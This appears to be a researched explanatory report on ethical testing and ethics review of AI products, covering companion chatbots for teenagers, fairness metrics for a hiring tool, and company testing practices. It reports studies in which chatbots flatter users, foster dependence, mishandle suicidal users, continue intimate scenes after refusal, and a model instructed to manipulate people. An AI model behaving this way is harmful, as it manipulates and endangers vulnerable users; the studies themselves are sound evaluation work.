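# Ethical testing of AI products before release, and ethics review from research through operation

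## What ethical testing and ethics review are

Before a company releases an AI product, it can test whether the product works and whether it treats people acceptably. The second kind of testing is called ethical testing. An AI product here means the model (the trained program that generates the answers) together with the interface, instructions, safeguards and business terms under which people use it. Many of the moral problems that can arise come from those additions to the model.

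A company might sell teenagers a companion chatbot that has a name and a personality, brings up last week's conversation, and answers at two in the morning. An accuracy test can show that the chatbot gets its facts right and stays in character, but not whether a lonely fifteen-year-old comes to depend on it or how it responds when she writes that she no longer wants to live. Nor does the test show whether the chatbot flatters her to keep her talking, or discourages her from telling her mother.

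A chatbot's replies can be easy to understand but clinically inappropriate. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which one investigator posed as a teenager in trouble with 25 of the most visited chatbots, 15 of them companions and 10 general assistants. The scripts dealt with suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use, and two paediatricians graded the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them. The companions earned the top mark for understandability in 71% of conversations but for clinical appropriateness in only 22%, and they pointed the teenager to a specific source of help in 11%. A developer who checked only for clarity would have passed most of the companions' conversations. The general assistants responded appropriately in 83% of conversations,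 so chatbots can evidently do much better than the companions did. The sample of 25 products was small, and no real teenager took part.

Dependence is harder to test for because it doesn't show up in any single answer. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examined 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers. Some users described comfort and recognition, and some described emotional dependence and disrupted schoolwork. People who post about a chatbot are not a random sample of its users, so the posts show that the problem exists but give little indication of how common it is. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites research that links more daily time with a chatbot to greater loneliness and dependence, but cautions that the result may not apply to adolescents. According to *I am here for you* (2025), a warm, relational style appeals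 most to adolescents who are already socially and emotionally vulnerable, so the average user is a poor guide to the risk.

### Ethical testing and its neighbours

Ethical testing is checking a product's behaviour against a stated moral requirement, such as fair treatment or not manipulating users, by a procedure that the product can fail. The last condition matters most because it rules out requirements too vague to test, such as "our companion respects young people". A tester can check the requirement "the companion never argues against a child's plan to tell an adult about abuse" by writing fifty conversations in which a child announces such a plan and counting those in which the companion argues against it.

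*Ethics Testing* (2026) takes its requirements from 17 principles that an earlier review had gathered from AI guidelines around the world, and treats fairness testing, which researchers already practise widely, as one case of ethics testing. Turning a principle into something measurable still takes a value judgement. *SEED-SET* (2026), a paper on testing autonomous systems such as drones, includes that judgement explicitly in its mathematics. It writes the ethical compliance of a system with policy $\pi$ (its way of behaving) in a scenario $x$ as an unknown function $f(\pi, x)$ with two parts. The objective part, $f_{\text{obj}}$, maps the scenario to measurable outcomes $y$, and the subjective part, $f_{\text{subj}}$, maps those outcomes to a score for how acceptable a person finds them. For the companion chatbot, $x$ might be a midnight conversation with a grieving user, and $y$ the length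 of the conversation and whether the chatbot mentioned a helpline. Logs can't determine whether three hours of comfort was kind or a way to keep the user talking, so that judgement belongs to $f_{\text{subj}}$.

Lawmakers have had the same difficulty. A New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, including flattery. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, who objects that several categories are broad or undefined, making it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. Testers need to know where that boundary is before they can begin testing.

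**Performance testing** checks whether the product does what its maker built it to do. How much it overlaps with ethical testing depends on the maker's goal. If the company advertises emotional support, a companion that misses a suicidal message fails both tests. If the company measures success in minutes of use, the two tests can conflict, because discouraging breaks may raise a companion's performance score.

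**Safety testing** looks for serious harm and for weaknesses that people can exploit. Its best-known method is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a product misbehave. Crisis handling falls under both safety and ethics, and its test results depend heavily on the script testers choose. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, reports that chatbots have become significantly better at answering explicit statements of suicidal intent. But it also reports that when the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested with the profile of a 13-year-old who self-harms, it received harmful content 44% of the time. Ethical testing is broader than safety testing, because flattery or a nudge to spend money can wrong a user without injuring anyone. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) separates a system's immediate output from its long-term effects, such as changes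 in how users behave, and argues that red teams should examine both. Dependence is a long-term effect, so a test made of single exchanges will miss it.

**Legal compliance** means meeting the rules in force, but a product can meet them and still behave badly. California's first law on companion chatbots, passed in 2025, requires a protocol for responding to suicidal users and a notice telling minors that they are talking to an AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas-Chacón and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, object that a protocol on file does not show how a chatbot acts when a child is in distress. The notice has a similar weakness, because knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress among the Reddit users whom Namvarpour and colleagues studied.

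The line between law and ethics is moving, though. In September 2026 California adopted Adam's Law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026), named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). From 1 July 2027, operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support or praising the child excessively. One test of those behaviours can serve both ethics and compliance. The law defines a child as anyone under 18, but the same behaviours raise much the same moral question when the user is a lonely nineteen-year-old.

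**An impact assessment** is a written forecast of who a system may affect and how. Adam's Law requires one, which it calls a risk assessment, before an operator offers a new or substantially modified companion. The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluation of four groups of harm: physical or financial, severe psychological, privacy and discrimination. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must justify running no other evaluations. The forecast therefore draws on test results, but it can also cover effects that no pre-release test can measure, such as what happens to friendships in a class where half the pupils have a companion.

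**An audit** examines a product or organisation against set criteria, and is usually done by people who did not build the product, though *Impact Matters!* (2026) also allows for internal audits. *Audit Cards* (2025) distinguishes the audit, which is the formal process, from the evaluation of the model within it. Some audits test a system's outputs; others, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) explains, are broader and include data management and documentation. The child safety audit in Adam's Law is closer to the broader kind. The auditor reports whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them, and describes the testing behind its safeguards, so an auditor could do much of the work without talking to the chatbot. Operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue do not need this audit until 2032.

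An ethics audit may not include an ethical test. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) notes that ethics-based audits usually lack specific benchmarks and rely on open-ended questions. These questions can reveal problems that nobody thought to specify, but they do not set a definite standard that the product could fail.

### From evidence to a decision

In an ethics review, named people use test results and other evidence to decide whether a project or product may go ahead, and on what conditions. It differs from the testing described above because it produces a decision rather than evidence.

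Suppose the companion refers users to help in 90% of crisis conversations during a test. To decide whether to sell the product, someone still has to judge whether one miss in ten is tolerable, and whether the fair comparison is with a school counsellor or with a teenager having nobody to talk to. Reviewers might approve the product for adults only, switch off its memory until a further test, or refuse approval. They may also consider things that no test measured, such as a subscription that charges more for affection.

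An assessment, however critical, counts as review only if there is a review point, a moment at which work may not continue until reviewers have decided. In *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), the American advocacy group Common Sense Media assessed Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other AI companions with a Stanford laboratory and concluded that nobody under 18 should use them, but it had no authority to hold the products back. Adam's Law produces risk assessments, test summaries and audits, and prosecutors can sue an operator that breaks it, but it names nobody whose approval the operator needs before launch, so the company still decides whether to release the product.

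### What people decide at each stage

A product such as the companion passes through research, development, launch and operation. In research, a research lead or whoever pays for the work usually decides whether to pursue the idea, such as studying how displays of affection change the time teenagers spend with a chatbot, and whose conversations to use as data. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (杨, 陈 and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai on ethical responses to superintelligence, lists questions to ask at this stage, including whether the purpose is legitimate and whether the task needs AI.

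During development, engineers and product managers decide how the companion behaves, including what it remembers and how it responds when a user tries to say goodbye. Adam's Law sets defaults for some of these choices when the user is a child, and only a parent can change them. The defaults turn off push notifications and memory between conversations, and they limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day.

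At launch, an executive normally decides whether to release the product, to whom and with what promises. This includes setting an age limit, which varies widely between companies. Of the 15 AI companions that Brewster and colleagues examined, nine set the minimum age at 18 and four at 13. Only five had any procedure for verifying age, even though typing in a date of birth counted as verification.

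Operation is the period in which real people use the product, including every later update. Decisions in this period are about when to swap in a new model, when to retest and when to withdraw the product. They should be based on monitoring in use, the planned collection of evidence about a product's effects after launch. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) shows how much there is to monitor: whether the system still works as intended, how people act on its output, whether it resists attack, whether it obeys the law and how it affects society. Power over these decisions is spread more widely than at launch. A product team may be able to ship an update without involving an executive, and outsiders gain a say they did not have before. For example, New York's attorney general can sue over a banned chatbot feature, and the penalties may include shutting the chatbot down.

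In companies, it has often been unclear who is responsible for ethical testing and review. *Operationalising AI ethics* (Morley, Kinsey and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 54 people who build or work with AI. Only 13% thought the executive team should have some responsibility for ethical design, and 24% assigned the responsibility to everyone involved. The survey is small and five years old, but it illustrates why a definition of ethics review has to include named people who are responsible for it, since no one has the authority to stop a launch when everyone shares the responsibility.

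The stages are also less orderly than a list suggests. 杨 and colleagues object that a linear sequence is poorly suited to large models that change continuously, and that its tools easily become compliance on paper only. The companion is an example of the first problem, since its development continues after launch. The stages are probably best read as four kinds of decision that a company may face several times, sometimes in the same week.

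### Where ethics committees come from

An ethics committee carries out ethics review inside an organisation or on its behalf. The model comes from medical research on human subjects. After the Nazi doctors' trial, the Nuremberg Code of 1947 made voluntary consent a condition of experiments on people. The World Medical Association adopted its Declaration of Helsinki in 1964, and in 1975 added that an independent committee should consider the plan of each experiment. In 1972 the American public learned that government doctors had observed Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, for forty years and withheld treatment. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which required review boards at institutions that took federal health money for research on people.

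That arrangement suits a study that has a written protocol, a known group of participants, and an end. The committee reads the protocol before the work starts, participants consent when they enrol, and researchers return to the committee if they want to change the protocol. Almost none of this applies to a companion chatbot. Its users click through terms of service, and some of the people it affects never use it, such as a classmate whose secrets a user types in. The product also keeps changing. *SEED-SET* assumes that the system's policy stays fixed during testing and that the tester knows the range of scenarios in advance. Those assumptions are reasonable for a week of testing, but unrealistic over a year of operation.

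Rules for research on human subjects fit these products poorly, as the study by Brewster and colleagues shows. The review board of Boston Children's Hospital exempted the study because it involved no human participants. The real teenagers who bring such crises to these products are not research participants either, so the rules do not by themselves require anyone to ask whether teenagers should have access to the product. Medicine's tradition of evaluating products fits better. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues point to children's medicines and medical devices, which undergo outside evaluation before sale and surveillance afterward, and they want companion chatbots to face new tests after every major update.

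Finding out whether companies ethically test their products before release means looking for tests that a product could have failed. Ethics review can happen once, before launch, or repeatedly, from research through development and launch into operation, an arrangement called full-process review. Which approach is better depends on where people make the decisions that protect or harm users, and on the burden of stopping to examine each one.

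## What an ethical test before release involves

Suppose a company is about to sell a hiring tool that reads job applications and passes some on to a recruiter. The company describes the tool as fair. To test that description before release, its staff have to choose the value at stake, name the people affected, turn the value into a claim that could be shown to be false, choose cases and measures, set a pass mark, run the test (often the easiest step), and record who accepted the remaining risk.

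### From a value to a pass mark

The values a company chooses to test for limit what it can find. If the company tests only for fairness, it will learn nothing about whether the tool exposes applicants' medical histories. Value-sensitive design, which the researcher Batya Friedman set out in the 1990s, gives designers a way to choose. They work out which values a technology affects, study the people and the setting, and examine how the technology supports or obstructs those values. Zhang, Zhou and Zheng (2025), in *Analysis on Measurement of Value Sensitivity with Artificial Intelligence Among Public*, asked 1,052 people about nine values in a Chinese online survey. Ratings of transparency most strongly predicted respondents' overall sensitivity to the ethics of AI, followed by fairness and job security, while ratings of information security had no significant effect. A company should still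 test security. The researchers suggest that people may worry less about it because governments and companies have improved it, and they warn against complacency.

The people a product affects are often not its users. A recruiter uses a hiring tool, but its results affect applicants, including some the developers never pictured, such as a nurse returning to work after six years of caring for a parent. The group at greatest risk is also not always the obvious one. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested companion apps and general chatbots with simulated users in suicidal crisis. The worst results came from a simulated elderly widow talking to a Character.AI persona called Bully Cheerleader, although much of the public worry about these products concerns teenagers.

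An ethical test needs a criterion specific enough for a product to fail. "The tool is fair" is too vague. A testable version is "Among applicants who can do the job, the tool passes the same share of each group, to within five percentage points." *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns broad principles, such as protecting intimacy between people, into specific prohibitions for chatbots that befriend their users, with advice from more than 30 psychologists and from safety staff at AI companies. A reader can check these prohibitions against a single reply. For example, a chatbot must not give unsolicited compliments, and must not present itself as a replacement for human company when a user is in distress.

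The testers next choose cases, which are a sample of the situations the product will meet. A sample chosen only because it is easy to get can mislead. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners picked numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it handles large numbers. Testing a hiring tool only on last year's graduates creates the same problem. Huang and colleagues started from 3.2 million real messages to ChatGPT, kept 322 of them, and had AI models rewrite others to produce 647 more.

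Human graders are slow, so many testers use a language model to score the results. *CompanionBench* (2026) warns that such a judge may favour models from its own family. Huang and colleagues faced this risk because their main judge was a Claude model and Claude models were among those being tested. They repeated the grading with OpenAI and Google models as judges, and the ranking hardly changed.

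The company should set the pass mark before it sees any results. In the study by Liao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 showed at least one harmful behaviour in 46.7% of conversations and five or more in 10%. A developer who sees both figures before choosing a threshold will be tempted to set it at five. Researchers guard against this by registering their plans in advance, as OpenAI and MIT did for the trial in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The pass mark also has to allow for chance. If a companion chatbot is tested in fifty conversations and never argues against a child's plan to tell an adult about abuse, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

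Testers should run the product as customers will get it, with its instructions, memory and age settings in place. They should run each test more than once, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. Liao and colleagues collected ten conversations for every combination of product, user and stage of crisis. Testers should also keep some cases secret so that developers can't train a model to pass them. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026 but withheld 229 longer conversations for this reason.

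Few products will pass every test, so someone has to sign a record accepting the remaining failures. For the hiring tool, the record might state that the head of product knows the tool undervalues people with career gaps, accepts this because recruiters will read those applications themselves, and must decide again at the next update. If the failures turn out to be worse than expected, the company can find out who knew about them and what safeguard that person was relying on.

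### Whether the measure captures the value

A company can follow all these steps and still measure the wrong thing. Its test would then have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a score is evidence about what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. Fairness and emotional dependence also have to be measured indirectly.

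Weak construct validity is common even in published tests. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks (standard tests for language models) from leading research conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, which the reviewers say is common for terms such as "harmlessness". Only 53% offered evidence that they measured what they claimed to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The review did not cover companies' private tests, which may be better or worse.

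Testers can check a measure by asking whether it covers all the important parts of the value and whether its scores predict what later happens to real people. They can also compare it with other measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that several measures of the same thing should produce scores that move together (convergent validity), and that the pattern of scores should also separate that thing from others (discriminant validity). For example, two tests of flattery should rank chatbots in roughly the same order. If the flattery score rises whenever a chatbot is merely polite, the test is probably measuring politeness.

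Hours of use are the easiest measure of dependence to collect, but they can mislead. Two teenagers may each spend two hours a day with a companion chatbot when only one of them has stopped seeing friends. In their study of teenagers' Reddit posts, Namvarpour and colleagues defined dependence by what had become secondary to the chatbot. Questionnaires can also fail to identify dependence. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, several items from existing dependence scales did not separate dependent participants from the others. On an item about difficulty controlling one's use, the typical answer in both groups was the lowest on the scale.

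A measure can also capture something real but too limited to show whether a product is safe. A chatbot can recognise a crisis and still handle it badly. Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85% of Liao and colleagues' conversations but produced five or more harmful behaviours in 82.5%. Warmth was also a poor guide, because the companion apps often listened without judgement but referred users to help far less often than the general chatbots did.

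### One hiring tool, several standards of fairness

Fairness can be measured in several reasonable ways, and these measures can contradict one another. In an example with invented numbers, the hiring tool screens 500 applicants from group A, of whom 250 are qualified, and 500 from group B, of whom 125 are qualified. It passes 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups.

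The tool passes 250 people from group A, of whom 200 are qualified and 50 are unqualified. It passes 175 people from group B, of whom 100 are qualified and 75 are unqualified.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of qualified applicants who pass | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Share of unqualified applicants who pass | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| Share of all applicants who pass | 50% | 35% | No, ratio 0.70 |
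| Share of passed applicants who are qualified | 80% | 57% | No |

A tester who compares error rates will approve the tool, but one who compares selection rates will reject it under the four-fifths benchmark, which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. US federal agencies adopted that benchmark in 1978 as a rule of thumb, and it does not settle whether an employer has discriminated. It may also lose its official standing, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring.

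No bug in the tool causes the conflict. Write $p$ for the share of a group that is qualified, $t$ for the share of qualified applicants the tool passes, and $f$ for the share of unqualified applicants it passes. The group's selection rate is

$$s = tp + f(1-p).$$

When $t$ and $f$ are the same for both groups, the gap in selection rates is

$$s_A - s_B = (t-f)(p_A-p_B) = 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15.$$

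The gap disappears only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people, or if $t=f$, in which case the tool is no better than a lottery. Something similar happens with the last row of the table. The odds that a passed applicant is qualified are

$$\frac{t}{f}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which gives 4 to 1 in group A and 4 to 3 in group B. If the groups differ in $p$, no tool that passes some qualified and some unqualified people can equalise both the error rates and the meaning of a pass.

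Alexandra Chouldechova published a result of this kind in 2016, during a dispute over software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have received a high-risk label. The vendor replied that a given score indicated much the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups, which could also be true. The same year, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for tools that give a score instead of a yes or no. Unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, a score can't indicate the same likelihood in both groups and also be equally accurate across groups, on average, both for people who have the predicted outcome and for those who don't.

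Improving one measure worsens another. Suppose the company meets the four-fifths benchmark by passing 25 more people from group B, chosen at random from those it rejected. About two of them will be qualified. The selection ratio rises to 0.80, but the tool now passes 26% of group B's unqualified applicants, and only 51% of the people it passes from group B are qualified. Suppose the company instead wants the same share of passing applicants to be qualified in each group, and manages to reject 50 more of group B's unqualified applicants without losing any qualified ones. That share is then 80% in both groups, but the selection ratio falls to 0.50. US law also restricts the use of different cut-offs by race or sex, so some repairs may not be legally available to the company.

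The right verdict depends on what the company owes to whom. Equal error rates suit the view that a qualified person's chances shouldn't depend on her group. Equal selection rates suit someone who thinks the groups' different starting points are unjust, or who doubts that the employer can tell who is qualified. Recruiters care whether a pass means the same thing for each group. Applicants from group B have reason to care too, because recruiters who notice that 43% of group B's passes are mistakes may start to discount all of them.

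The doubt about who is qualified is again a problem of construct validity. If the company took the label "qualified" from past managers' ratings, the label may reflect those managers' prejudices. Suppose the managers rated 50 people in group B unqualified who could in fact do the job, and the tool passes ten of them, the same rate as for everyone else labelled unqualified. Group B then has 175 qualified applicants, of whom 110 pass. That is 63%, against 80% for group A, so the error rates in the table were equal only because the label was wrong.

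### Manipulation, dependence and dignity

Testers combine several methods to assess manipulation, emotional dependence and loss of dignity, because no single number can measure them even when everyone agrees on a standard. Hiring outcomes are easier to measure because testers can count who passes.

The cheapest tests use scripted conversations. *INTIMA* (2025) sorts a chatbot's replies into those that reinforce companionship, those that maintain boundaries and those that do neither. Huang and colleagues ran 3,147 checks on each of 26 models, and the lowest violation rate was 13.8%, for Grok 4.7. Across all the models, the most frequent violations were failing to disclose being an AI when a user seemed to take the chatbot for a person, and offering itself in place of human relationships, both at 63% of the relevant checks. Testing single replies somewhat understates the violations. In the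 withheld longer conversations, every model tested in both settings broke at least one requirement more often, partly because it gave more replies.

A fixed script also doesn't adapt to what the chatbot says, as *CompanionBench* points out. Liao and colleagues, who work at Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI, had a language model play the user instead. The model played six personas, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, at two stages of crisis, thinking about suicide and planning it. The researchers collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each with products already on the market. Companion apps averaged 15.1 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation, and general chatbots averaged 5.0. The share of conversations with five or more instances ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 92.5% for a Character.AI persona called Therapist.

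Six experts reviewed whether that test's definitions of harmful and protective behaviour made sense, and they agreed on nearly all of them. They did not check the grades that the AI judge gave. Only four of the six accepted the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most when the simulated users of companion apps moved from thinking to planning. The researchers revised the definitions after the panel's comments, but the ranking of products still seems more reliable than the count for that behaviour.

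*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) combined adversarial testing, or red teaming, with a trial on consenting users. The Google DeepMind team recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for nine experiments on public policy, investment and health. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, then either read information cards or talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had secretly instructed to move them in one direction. They told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, in one version of the test and not to deceive in the other. Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

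In the policy experiments, the team found the tactics in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. Despite this gap, the researchers found no significant difference in how much the two versions changed minds on policy, and both beat the cards on most measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion. Counting tactics is still worthwhile, because trying to bypass someone's judgement wrongs that person even when the attempt fails. But the count is a poor measure of a chatbot's influence. Measuring changes of opinion is also flawed, since some participants may have changed their minds because they heard a good argument.

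The results also varied by topic and country. The model was most effective on investment and least effective on health. Participants in India responded differently from those in Britain and the United States on most measures. A company that plans to sell a financial adviser in India would learn little from a British trial about health.

A test for dependence has to run long enough to show how people's responses change over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to chatbots of different warmth for four weeks of short weekday conversations. They controlled the warmth by adjusting the model's internal activity, much as a drug trial varies the dose. People rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale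 in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Attachment grew over the same period. Users of the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month, while the researchers found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. A one-day test would have shown the warm versions' appeal but missed these changes. A test that compared only the coldest and warmest versions would have missed that appeal and attachment both peaked at moderate warmth.

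Randomisation makes such a trial informative. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the OpenAI and MIT trial, in which 981 adults used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it longer each day ended up more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers assigned the type of voice and the topic at random, but not the time people spent, so heavy use may cause dependence, or people prone to dependence may use the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

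Trials on people raise their own ethical questions. Because Akbulut and colleagues told participants about charities that did not exist, an internal ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards. A company could hardly justify enrolling lonely fifteen-year-olds in a trial to find out whether its AI companion makes them dependent. For such users it has to rely on simulated conversations and trials with adults, though neither is a close substitute.

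Dignity is the hardest of the three to test, partly because averages are a poor measure of it. If a video-interview tool humiliates one applicant in a hundred, treating the other ninety-nine politely does not make up for it. Developers may also not know what people find degrading, so they have reason to consult those affected before writing the test cases. Applicants, for example, might object less to being rejected than to having no way to explain a gap in their work history. Namvarpour and colleagues found a complaint of this kind in Reddit posts, where some users described AI companions that continued an intimate scene after the user had explicitly refused. Even without a complete theory of dignity, developers can require the companion to stop when a user says no and count any continuation as a failure.

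### The objection that ethics cannot be tested

A sceptic can accept all of these studies and still deny that they test ethics, because people disagree about what fairness is, and the right reply to a grieving user depends on details that no script contains. Once a company has a score, it will also work on raising that score, which may not make the product more ethical.

The usual reply is that testers can check specific claims even when they can't check a whole value such as fairness. People who disagree about fairness can still agree that the selection ratio is 0.70, and those who reject the four-fifths benchmark can use that figure to argue for another standard. Huang and colleagues likewise offer their checks as evidence even to readers who don't share their worry about artificial friends. They account for context partly by treating each requirement as a default that an informed adult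 can override, for instance by asking for role-play. This works for easy cases, but a reply can meet every requirement and still be wrong for a particular user, such as a widower.

Companies may well work to improve their scores, and sometimes this helps users. Grok's violation rate fell from 67.3% to 13.8% in 19 months. xAI released the latest version after the opening messages had become public, so it could in principle have trained the model on them. But that version also had the lowest violation rate on the conversations that Huang and colleagues had withheld, which suggests that its behaviour really had changed.

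The reply works only if developers draw conclusions no broader than the claims they tested. Huang and colleagues say that the behaviours they count are precursors of harm, and do not claim that a single violation hurts anyone. Results on one claim may also not carry over to another. On Huang and colleagues' checks, the violation rate of Grok 4.3, an earlier version, was less than twice that of GPT-5.5. In the crisis conversations of Liao and colleagues, Grok 4.3 was about five times as likely as GPT-5.5 to produce five or more harmful behaviours. A developer who had tested only for flattery and false intimacy would have had little warning of that difference.

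## How much ethical testing companies do

Companies that work with AI usually do something about ethics before a release. But the people who build and manage these products report training courses or privacy checks more often than tests that a product could fail. The evidence comes from interviews, surveys, developers' own test reports and, since the autumn of 2026, outsiders who work inside the largest developers. It is better at showing which checks exist than whether a bad result has ever delayed a launch.

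### Inside the release process

The most detailed account of how ethics checks fit into a product launch is a few years old. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, five selling mainly to businesses and three running social media platforms. The interviews took place between February and July 2023, when several participants saw their companies rushing to add generative AI to their products.

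The companies with more mature programmes had a regular procedure, especially for products that legal and policy staff had flagged as high-risk. The product team wrote documentation, which could include a risk or impact assessment, fairness figures and benchmark comparisons. The product then went through several checkpoints, where assigned people reviewed and approved that stage of the release. One participant described this as just another review, alongside those for privacy, accessibility and security. Ethics staff and senior leaders read the documents and formed their own view. Leaders sometimes questioned the criteria or suspected that a team had picked flattering data.

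Ethics staff then negotiated with the product team over what had to change and when. Essential fixes had to come before release, while slower ones got lower priority, and teams spread some of them over several later releases. Before launch, a company working this way might stop its hiring tool from reading dates of birth, but put off collecting better data on people with career gaps. That can be reasonable if somebody checks at the next release that the fix was made. The interviews give some reason to doubt that it will be, because product teams tended to keep postponing ethics work that was not among their own goals.

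Approval also means little if the reviewers can't say no. One scientist joined a high-priority project three months before launch and got the message: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." That scientist's employer had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. In a dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team kept the feature, which it thought would help sell the product, and accepted stricter settings elsewhere. People at different companies said their employers had already known about problems that dominated the news after a launch. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a product went untested or was released despite failing its test.

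Some testers couldn't get direct access to the real product. One said that product teams didn't give ethics staff a connection that matched the public version, so the only effective way to audit that version was to write scripts that scraped its output.

Everyone in the study worked on ethics, so the study gives one side of these arguments. Product managers, who usually make the final decision in these accounts, might describe the same launches differently.

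### What practitioners report

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product management, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. About half of those surveyed were product managers, and most of the others worked in marketing, design or engineering. About 80% had adopted at least one of eight listed practices. The researchers divided these into actions that one person can take with few resources and actions that need money, training or other people's support.

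| Practice | Share reporting it | Resources needed |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting data privacy | 46.9% | Low |
| Taking training in responsible AI | 42.6% | High |
| Asking about the limits of the data or model | 38.3% | Low |
| Building in transparency, such as documentation | 30.7% | Low |
| Using methods that explain a model's output | 30.4% | High |
| Testing for fairness or bias | 30.0% | High |
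| Auditing generative AI tools | 25.4% | High |
| Adversarial testing or red teaming | 14.2% | High |
| None of these | 19.8% | |

The practices closest to ethical testing are bias testing, audits and adversarial testing. They are also the least common.

The survey's figure of 14.2% may underestimate how many companies run adversarial tests, and it does not show that 86% of AI products go on sale without them. The survey was open to people who merely used generative AI in their daily work, and more respondents worked in manufacturing and retail than in IT. Even at a company that sells an AI product, a specialist team may test it this way without involving the product manager.

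Other considerations suggest that the figures are too high. Respondents ticked boxes about their own good behaviour, and nobody checked how long an "audit" had taken. Some respondents may also have answered carelessly. About 77% named a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like as a challenge, while 27% ticked "none" on the same list. These add up to more than 100%, so either some people ticked both or the published table contains an error. Google funded the study, though the results do not make the industry look good.

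A survey of people closer to AI development found more activity. For *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. About three-quarters of them had experience developing AI products. Of the 60 managers and executives who answered a question about their company, 52% said it regularly audited its AI systems for ethics, and 60% said it trained employees in AI ethics. In answer to a similar question, 64.5% of developers and about 53% of the analysts who write product requirements said their company assessed ethical risks and impacts.

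Some of the developers' explanations suggest that the 64.5% figure may be too high. One developer described the security team's regular checks, and another wrote only "Peer reviews". Neither necessarily includes a test of how the product treats people.

This survey's figure of 52% reporting audits and the other's 25.4% could both be right, because the surveys asked different people different questions. Baldwin and colleagues asked managers what their companies did, while Smith and colleagues asked people, many of whom didn't develop AI, what they had done themselves. With only 60 respondents, chance alone could move the 52% about 13 percentage points either way, even in a random sample of managers. This sample wasn't random. Baldwin and colleagues recruited people through a paid survey site and online forums, and had to discard 24 participants whose answers looked AI-generated.

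Self-reports are more useful for comparing practices than for measuring any one of them. If people exaggerate everything to a similar degree, they still take training courses more often than they attack their own products. Self-reports are also a good source on who people believe is responsible. But survey answers don't show what pass mark a company set, whether its test cases resembled real use or what happened after a failure. Learning those details requires test records or an observer, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they did not watch anyone at work.

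### What the largest developers publish

The largest developers document their testing better. With most major models they publish a system card, a report on the tests they ran and the results. The 2025 cards cover models that are now several generations old, but they show which tests these companies had made routine by then.

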